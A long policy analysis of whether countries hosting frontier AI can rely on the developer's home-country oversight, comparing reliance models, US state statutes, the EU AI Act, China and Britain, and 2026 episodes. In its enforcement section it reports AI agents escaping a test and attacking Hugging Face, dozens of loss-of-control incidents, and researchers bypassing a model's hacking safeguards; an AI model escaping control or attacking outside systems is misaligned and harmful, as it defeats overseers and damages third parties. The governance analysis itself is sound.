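# Can a host country rely on an AI developer's home-country safety oversight?

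## What does it mean to rely on another country's oversight?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Very few companies train them, and nearly all are based in the United States or China. The think tank CNAS reports in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that the two countries account for ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites another CNAS finding, that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Most other countries access such models through cloud services and programming interfaces that foreign companies run.

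A company makes the decisions that matter most for safety once, in one place. It picks the training data, chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, and decides how safe the model must be before release. The same model is then used in perhaps a hundred countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, but the images can appear wherever the model is used. Governments there have to deal with companies they "cannot license or tax".

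A developer's *home country* is where it has its headquarters and makes its main safety decisions. A *host country* is any other country where people use the developer's models. The EU counts as one host because a single AI law covers all its member states. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

A host country could test every model itself before letting anyone use it, or do nothing and trust that someone in the developer's home country has checked. Most of the realistic options lie in between, and regulators of other products call them *reliance*. In the World Health Organization's widely borrowed definition, a regulator that relies on another body gives significant weight to that body's assessment when reaching its own decision, and remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision (WHO, 2021). More loosely, reliance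 is any use by one regulator of another's work in place of its own, while it stays responsible for the result.

A host country that has never examined how the home country supervises a developer still depends on that supervision, but nobody in its government has decided to rely on it or will answer for the outcome. This is exposure, which probably describes most host countries today better than reliance does.

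### Policy, law and authority

"Home-country governance" of AI covers a company's own policy, a home-country law that may bind the company to that policy, and a home-country authority that may enforce the law. The policy can exist without the law, and the law can exist without an authority to enforce it.

Suppose a company called Tern trains models in country A and sells access to them in country B. Tern has a *group-level safety policy*, a single document on how it tests, secures and releases its models everywhere (companies often call this a frontier safety framework). The policy promises that before every release, Tern will test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. When a rival is about to launch, Tern skips the test. It has broken its promise but probably no law, because country A has no AI statute.

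The next year, A's parliament passes a law that requires developers to follow their own published policies, but it doesn't assign an agency to check on them or fund any inspectors. Tern skips the test again, which is now illegal, and nobody finds out.

Then A creates a safety agency with technical staff, a right to inspect Tern and the power to fine it. B's government could still be making a mistake if it relaxed. If the agency exists to protect A's residents, it has little reason to check how the model behaves in B's language or in B's hospitals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) raised the same worry about foreign dealers in swaps, a type of financial contract. Its *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2021) repeats an earlier warning that the SEC could hardly accept foreign oversight aimed solely at a dealer's local business.

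Technical capacity can also exist without legal power. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that eleven had set up a body to evaluate AI models. Only one of those bodies, the European Commission's *AI Office*, can act on what it finds. It enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can show that they comply through the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary EU code. The other ten bodies can do little more than publish alarming findings or advise a minister.

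A company-wide policy also does not settle which legal entity is responsible for it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) describes a multinational that buys one AI system and uses it in both European and African subsidiaries. A group-wide policy does not make the group a single legal actor. Each subsidiary's role depends on who develops, supplies, controls and uses the system, and the practical difficulty is getting the evidence. The same problem seems to arise when a company sells AI. Tern's parent company in A made the promise, but a regulator in B still has to work out which Tern entity, if any, it can hold to that promise, and where the test results are.

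### The ladder of reliance

A host country can rely on another country's oversight to different degrees. The table lists the arrangements by how much work they leave to the host, from most to least.

| Rung | What the host does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Hears what the home regulator has found, then does its own work | A neighbour warns you about a builder, and you check his references yourself |
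| Using another regulator's report | Reads the foreign assessment instead of repeating it, then makes its own decision | A second doctor reads the first hospital's scan and decides on the treatment |
| Substituted compliance | Keeps its own rule, but lets a foreign firm meet it by obeying a comparable home rule, usually under conditions | A university lets an exchange student meet its statistics requirement with a course she passes abroad |
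| Equivalence | Formally finds that a foreign regime achieves the same results as its own | A university accepts every school-leaving certificate from a particular country |
| Mutual recognition | Agrees with another country that each will accept the other's tests, inspections or approvals | Two countries honour each other's driving licences |
| Full deference | Lets the home regulator's decision take effect without a decision of its own | Parents leave a child with the grandparents for the summer, under the grandparents' rules |

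Medical device regulation provides examples of the lower rungs. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), which an international forum of device regulators wrote for its peers, describes an authority with few staff to monitor products already on sale. Another regulator tells this authority whenever it pulls an unsafe device from the market. The authority then reviews the decision, considers local conditions and decides whether to do the same. Singapore's regulator goes a step further by shortening its own review of devices that a recognised foreign regulator has approved, though it can ask for more data and makes the final decision.

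Such a shortcut works only if the device on sale in Singapore is the one the foreign regulator examined. WHO calls this "sameness of product" and wants regulators to verify it under every form of reliance. Verifying it for a pill or a pacemaker is mostly paperwork. But an AI developer can change a model's safeguards, or the tools it may use, without renaming the product, so a test report from March may describe a version no longer in use by June.

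*Substituted compliance* lets a foreign firm meet certain host-country rules by obeying comparable rules at home, but it does not exempt the firm from the host's rules. In 2021, for example, the SEC allowed UBS and Credit Suisse to meet certain American rules on risk control, internal supervision and record keeping by obeying the Swiss ones. The American rules still applied, so a bank that broke the relevant Swiss rule would also break American law, and the SEC kept its powers to inspect and punish. The SEC also required a cooperation agreement with the Swiss regulator and a legal opinion that the banks could lawfully open their books to American inspectors. The banks could not use substituted compliance for fraud rules. The SEC's order was a *comparability determination*, a written decision in which a US financial regulator finds a foreign rule comparable and sets conditions.

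Under *equivalence*, the host country assesses the foreign regime rather than how one firm meets one rule. IOSCO (2015), the international body of securities regulators, reports that Singapore's financial authority admits foreign investment funds only if their home laws and practices protect investors at least as well as Singapore's do. *Mutual recognition* adds reciprocity. Britain and Australia, for example, accept some of each other's safety certificates for medical devices.

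Full deference is rarer. Under Canada's "passport" system, a company that wants to sell shares in several provinces files its prospectus with the regulator in one province, normally the one where it has its head office. Once that regulator clears it, the other provinces treat the clearance as their own. IOSCO notes that such systems depend on closely harmonised rules and are hard to build outside an integrated bloc.

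Real arrangements do not fit this ranking neatly. A mutual agreement about one narrow test can require less trust than a one-sided finding that a whole foreign regime is equivalent. The terminology also varies. In 2015 IOSCO treated substituted compliance as a way of recognising foreign regimes, but a 2019 IOSCO report classed it as "national treatment", in which a host applies its own rules to foreign and domestic firms alike. Financial regulators also use "deference" to cover substituted compliance, recognition and passports, as in *IOSCO report good practices on processes for deference* (2020). Asking who makes the decision and whether the host can still stop the product is safer than relying on the label.

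### Why hosts rely, and what they give up

The most obvious reason to rely on another country's oversight is that experts are scarce. Few people can judge whether a vaccine trial was sound, and fewer can tell whether a frontier model would help someone attack a power grid. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) argues for reliance on the grounds that an agency that does not repeat a foreign review can assign its staff to work that no foreign agency will do for it, such as monitoring its own market for harm.

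Reliance is not limited to poor countries, and a WHO survey found it especially common among well-resourced regulators. The American and European medicines agencies accept each other's inspections of drug factories, and the American agency reviews some cancer treatments jointly with foreign regulators, according to RAPS's *WHO drafts recommendations for regulatory reliance*.

Duplicated work also costs money. Since 2008, a company that lawfully offers securities in Australia or New Zealand has been able to offer them in the other country with the same disclosure document. Australia's regulator surveyed ten firms that had done so. Some could quantify their savings, which ranged from about 55 to 95 percent, mostly in legal and documentation costs. The survey was small and the two countries have very similar law, so there is little reason to expect the same savings elsewhere. But avoiding duplication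 almost certainly saves some money, and a developer facing sixty separate national test regimes would have a fair complaint.

Two countries' rules can also differ or conflict. Financial firms told IOSCO that they sometimes faced two sets of requirements they could not satisfy at once. AI laws have produced few such direct conflicts, but they already differ. Schwab and colleagues point out that the EU presumes a model carries "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions. A model between the two thresholds can therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Korean category.

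A host that relies on another country's oversight gives up direct knowledge. A regulator that runs its own tests learns things that rarely reach a summary report, such as which requests the company resisted or how narrowly a model passed. IOSCO adds that identical rules are not enough, because someone still has to check whether the foreign supervisor enforces them. With AI, the gap in the host's knowledge is probably largest for *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. The host cannot observe this use through its own market, so it knows only what the developer or the home authority chooses to pass on.

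A host country that relies on another country's oversight also gives up some power to act. In the EU, a financial firm authorised in one member state can use a "passport" to operate in the others. IOSCO found that host regulators there have limited means to keep such a firm out or challenge its home authorisation, and often have to take their concerns to the home regulator first. Some regulators told IOSCO that they were reluctant to "outsource" regulation because a foreign regulator's failure would damage their own market.

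IMDRF advises agencies to keep the freedom to change or end a reliance programme. This is sound advice, but that freedom may shrink the longer an agency relies on others, because after ten years it may have nobody left who knows how to do the tests.

Refusing to rely on another country's oversight also leaves gaps in what a host can see. Regulators that apply their own rules to firms abroad told IOSCO that foreign law sometimes limited or barred their access to a firm's records, or stopped them from inspecting it. A host that insists on overseeing a foreign AI developer itself could face the same restrictions after spending a good deal more on oversight.

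### Where there is a record

Countries have faced these trade-offs in other fields. In 1969, WHO set up a scheme to help countries get assurance about the quality of imported medicines, and in 1995 EU members began to recognise each other's medicine approvals through a formal procedure. Securities and derivatives regulators have negotiated over whose rules apply to global banks. Countries also import meat from foreign slaughterhouses, let in aircraft that a foreign authority certified, and allow personal data to flow to places with different privacy laws. In each of these fields, something crosses a border, a home-country authority has legal power over whoever made or handles it, and host countries have had years to find out, sometimes through bad experience, whether that authority did its job.

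AI has hardly any such history. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the most evident gaps. Sharing information is the most basic form of reliance, and the more demanding forms are even less developed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists mutual recognition of AI safety rules as something for governments to create, and notes that few countries take part in joint assessments of frontier risks.

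## What oversight do frontier developers face at home?

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities or to get permission before releasing them. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a comparison of the state statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In December 2026, a host country relying on American oversight would depend on voluntary federal tests, a California statute in force for less than a year, two more state laws that start in January 2027, and general consumer law.

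### Voluntary testing in Washington

The main federal document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer can also decline, because the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

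The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, already evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements. CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, lists five companies with such agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These include most of the American frontier developers, but not Meta.

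The White House considered stronger oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, then spoke of a process in which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order kept only the voluntary version. Ten days later the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, so it evidently has compulsory powers and will use them when it sees a national security reason.

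The federal tests appeal to a host country because the testers are competent and see the model early. But the testers look for threats to American security, and CAISI cannot stop a release. The order provides for sharing the cyber assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention foreign governments. A host has no right to the results, though it might get them through an intelligence partnership or an informal request.

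The administration has also tried to stop the states from filling the gap. According to CSIS, it planned in July 2025 to steer federal AI money away from states with "onerous" rules, ordered the creation of a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and asked Congress in March 2026 for a light federal law that would override them. California's statute does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a foreign regulator that relied on the statute could lose it through an act of Congress that the regulator had no influence over.

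### The state laws

California passed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares what each law requires of the largest developers.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties only from January 2028 |
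| Who has the full duties | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
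| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; no outside audit | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services | An independent auditor, who reports to the developer |
| Who can punish | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

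SB 53 legally requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, whether it uses outside evaluators, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it manages risk from internal deployment. The developer sets the danger thresholds itself. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

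California has not made anyone responsible for inspecting frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal deployment, but the statute gives it no right to enter a laboratory or run its own tests. CSIS found that a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator entered the bill in July 2025 but was gone from the final text. New York's bill lost the same requirement after fierce opposition. California's officials therefore depend on what developers tell them, what they can subpoena, and what whistleblowers may report. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but not staff who report them to a foreign regulator.

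New York is setting up something closer to a supervisor. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law, issue rules and publish an annual report. But amendments weakened the Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million). For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, and any deterrent would have to come from publicity or a court order.

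The audit is the most useful part of the Illinois law for an outsider. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year who has no financial interest in it, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor certifies whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, which includes following its own framework, but need not test any model. The company then publishes a redacted report, and the state is also entitled only to a redacted report.

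From January 2027, a large developer will also need to have a current disclosure statement on file and its fee paid before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement identifies the company and its owners, among other things. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a condition of entry, but it falls well short of a safety approval.

The statutes mostly exclude harms below a high threshold. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that gave dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, one patient at a time, would not meet that definition. The definition of a cyberattack covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it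 would probably exclude an attack on a hospital by a criminal gang that used a model for help.

The computing threshold is another weakness, because training methods keep getting more efficient and a developer can reach the frontier with less computing. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside these laws however capable it was. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and, as CSIS notes, the EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. California partly anticipated the problem by requiring its Department of Technology to send the legislature yearly recommendations on the definitions from January 2027, but the definitions will change only if the legislature acts.

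Most of what the states learn will stay in the United States. California exempts incident reports and internal-deployment summaries from its public records law. Its officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Illinois has nearly the same list, and neither list includes a foreign authority. California's emergency office will publish a yearly report from January 2027, but the data will be anonymised and aggregated. A regulator in Brasília could therefore learn that several serious incidents happened, but not which models were involved or whether Brazilians use them.

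New York and Illinois are a little like host countries, because several leading developers have their headquarters in California. Both states could have left oversight to California, but they wrote their own statutes, copying most of California's.

### What the first enforcement actions show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone furthest at federal level. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) traces them to an investigation the agency began in the summer. On 26 October the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic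 executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

A home authority with no AI statute can thus still compel a developer to open its files, which a host regulator could not easily do from abroad. But the FTC is using consumer protection powers, which let it ask whether a company misled its users or harmed them unfairly. A company that was honest about taking a terrible risk might have a good defence. An outside regulator would also find it hard to tell how much the FTC's demands are about safety. The only company whose executives the FTC has confirmed summoning is Anthropic, which had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi read the demands as apparently confirming that warning.

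California's case is further along. On 16 November 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The state announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and filed the lawsuit only about four months after the incident.

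Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. SB 53 may fit the facts badly. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported an injury from the July attack, and lawyers could dispute whether it involved that kind of deception. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's framework.

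According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, a host country relying on OpenAI's publications would have known about roughly a third of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling investigators. No court has yet tested these allegations.

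The money at stake is hard to estimate. The state seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. The court could count differently, and the state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. An order forcing OpenAI to change how it runs tests would matter much more. It would protect people everywhere, because the company does this testing for the whole world, but only as a side effect of protecting Californians.

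Other American states pressed OpenAI without waiting for California. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that made their own demands of the company after the break-in.

So the authorities are willing to act, at least after a widely reported failure, and they can get access to documents and executives. There is much less evidence that anyone in the United States routinely inspects developers before something goes wrong.

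### China and Britain

China requires checks before launch, but they largely target other risks. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can also require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithm works. In practice, it can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, a power no American authority has over a new model.

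A 2024 technical standard for these checks lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025, does cover loss of control and help with biological weapons, but it is guidance.

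The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there, and they do not require a separate check of versions sold abroad. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a hospital in Nairobi may run a modified copy that no Chinese official has examined. A host country that relied on the Chinese regime would get much assurance about political content, which it may not need, but little about the dangers that American state laws address.

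Britain has skilled testers but no frontier AI statute. Its government's AI Security Institute, which CSIS notes was until recently called the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, including some before release. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. Britain is mostly a host, but Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company, is headquartered in London, so some of the decisions that make a country a "home" are probably made in Britain. British law does not regulate them as frontier safety decisions.

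### How the states would accept federal rules

Nobody designed these regimes for foreign regulators to rely on. But all three American state laws contain an unusually explicit clause on how to rely on another authority, the federal government.

Suppose a federal agency issues guidance under which developers report critical safety incidents within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt a regulation designating the guidance if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Ten days is stricter than California's fifteen, so the guidance could qualify. Once it is designated, a developer can file a declaration choosing the federal rule, and then meets its Californian reporting duty by following the guidance. If the developer reports on the twelfth day, it has broken California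 law, even though the state's own deadline has not passed and the guidance may carry no federal penalty. The same guidance would not qualify in New York or Illinois, which both require reports within 72 hours.

This is substituted compliance, similar to what the SEC granted the Swiss banks. The developer can end the arrangement by withdrawing its declaration, and California's office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

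Morrison Foerster explains that California and New York would defer to a federal rule only on incident reporting, while Illinois would also defer on safety frameworks and audits. Illinois sets a higher bar for the federal rule, which must match the state's incident reporting requirements, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own.

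California and New York also differ on whether the state would still see incident reports if developers followed a federal rule instead. California will accept a rule that sends reports only to the federal government. New York requires developers that take the federal route to send copies to its own office, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York's version seems clearly better, because copying a report takes little effort and a regulator that never sees one will find it hard to judge whether relying on federal oversight is working.

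So far, the clauses have very little to apply to. The June executive order contains no incident-reporting standard or audit requirement, so its voluntary framework, as described, could not meet the conditions. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses are also meant to protect the state laws, because letting developers satisfy state and federal requirements at once makes a court less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state ones without saying so.

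None of the three clauses lets a developer comply with another state's law instead. Under this mechanism, even full compliance with SB 53 does not count as compliance in Illinois, although the two statutes share whole paragraphs.

### Does the EU accept foreign oversight of models?

The EU AI Act has no equivalent clause for model providers. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 lists three ways to show compliance, and obeying a foreign law is not one of them. A provider can follow an approved code of practice, meet a European harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

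An American developer could still use its home-country paperwork under the last of these options. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes the Commission's guidelines for this option. A company that has not signed the Code of Practice should explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. It could submit its SB 53 framework as part of that explanation. This is the rung on the ladder of reliance where a regulator reads someone else's report and then makes its own decision.

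Kodama and Chen show that the Code and California's SB 53 both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only the Code covers harmful manipulation. The Code's cyber category is also broader than SB 53's, which is limited to autonomous attacks. The Code calls for independent external evaluation of new frontier models unless they are similar to models already shown to be safe, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

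Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets a testing body in a non-EU country do the work of a European "notified body", an organisation that certifies products against EU rules. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the testing body must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. Notified bodies examine certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric tools, but have no role in supervising general-purpose models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter and leaves to the AI Office. Even with a transatlantic agreement, an American laboratory could only certify a biometric system against European rules. Article 39 therefore does not recognise American rules, although it is the provision people are most likely to mistake for a recognition clause.

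EU data protection law lets the Commission find that a whole country protects personal data adequately, after which data can flow there without further authorisation. The AI Act gives the Commission no such power for models. The Act does require the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when helping to draw up codes of practice, so foreign rules can influence EU requirements without replacing them.

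An American legislator has proposed that his state recognize European safety rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, which are in a code that companies join voluntarily, or by entering into a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law that Illinois enacted in July, SB 315, accepts only federal rules.

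## How has dependence on US oversight worked for other countries so far?

Other countries came to depend on American decisions about frontier AI without formally choosing to. Three episodes in 2026 tested that dependence: a dispute over who could examine Anthropic's Mythos model, a sudden American ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models, and a series of break-ins by AI agents that escaped during cybersecurity tests.

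### Who got to examine Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly, because it believed the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other organisations it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

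Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and published its results the following Monday. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute had also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

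The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. But the results are the kind of information a host government wants, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had already acted on them.

The EU had nothing comparable. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Despite those talks, the German agency had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

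Britain got better access to Mythos than the EU did, although it had no legal power to demand it and the EU had both the AI Act and Anthropic's signature on its Code of Practice. The Decoder attributes this to technical ability. The British institute had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing at least 16 models, so a developer could expect to learn something from it. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill senior posts, partly because of rigid pay scales. This explanation is probably right, but the AI Office also could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that this was why the company could leave the EU out.

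The White House then tried to keep the group of users small. On 29 April an administration official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan covered 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), and Anthropic wanted to include organisations in Japan. Security was one reason for the opposition. Another was that new users might leave too little computing power for the US government's own use of Mythos, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which summarises a report in the newspaper Nikkei. A home government can reasonably care about its own computing power, but that concern is unrelated to whether access would make Japan more or less safe.

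European politicians pressed for access throughout May. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined, citing short notice. OpenAI meanwhile gave the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman promising that the EU would get access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers started in August.

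Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco in late May. It was the first offer of access outside the United States and Britain, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* of 1 June (Dubois and Murgia, 2026).

ENISA then waited about three months. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. On 12 June the US government banned all foreign access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September.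 By contrast, ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the US government. It certainly had a veto from 12 to 30 June, when Anthropic needed a US licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5. Before that, the White House had objected to wider access but had not used any legal power to prevent it, and Anthropic made its offer to the EU a month after the objection became public. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners after the licence requirement ended. US consent therefore seems to have mattered for months, although the law required it for less than three weeks. Europe's own security arrangements account for some of the remaining delay.

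The British case suggests that a host country can learn a lot about a foreign model without legal power over the developer, if it employs people whose opinion the developer values. But Britain got its access through an agreement that gave it no say over who else could use Mythos. For the EU, the early British report was a partial substitute for its own tests, but it went out of date as the model changed. By September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received.

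The wait did not necessarily put Europeans in greater danger. Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) notes that early fears about attackers using Mythos "now seem overstated". The EU lacked the means to check this itself.

### The export ban of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. The US government and the British institute both helped test those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government banned foreigners from using either model.

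The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bracy cites in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

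The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. This one covered any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

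The department was stretching both. It had never before applied export controls to a model as such, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A rule about hostile intelligence services now also applied to a nurse in Lyon who used Fable to summarise her notes. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

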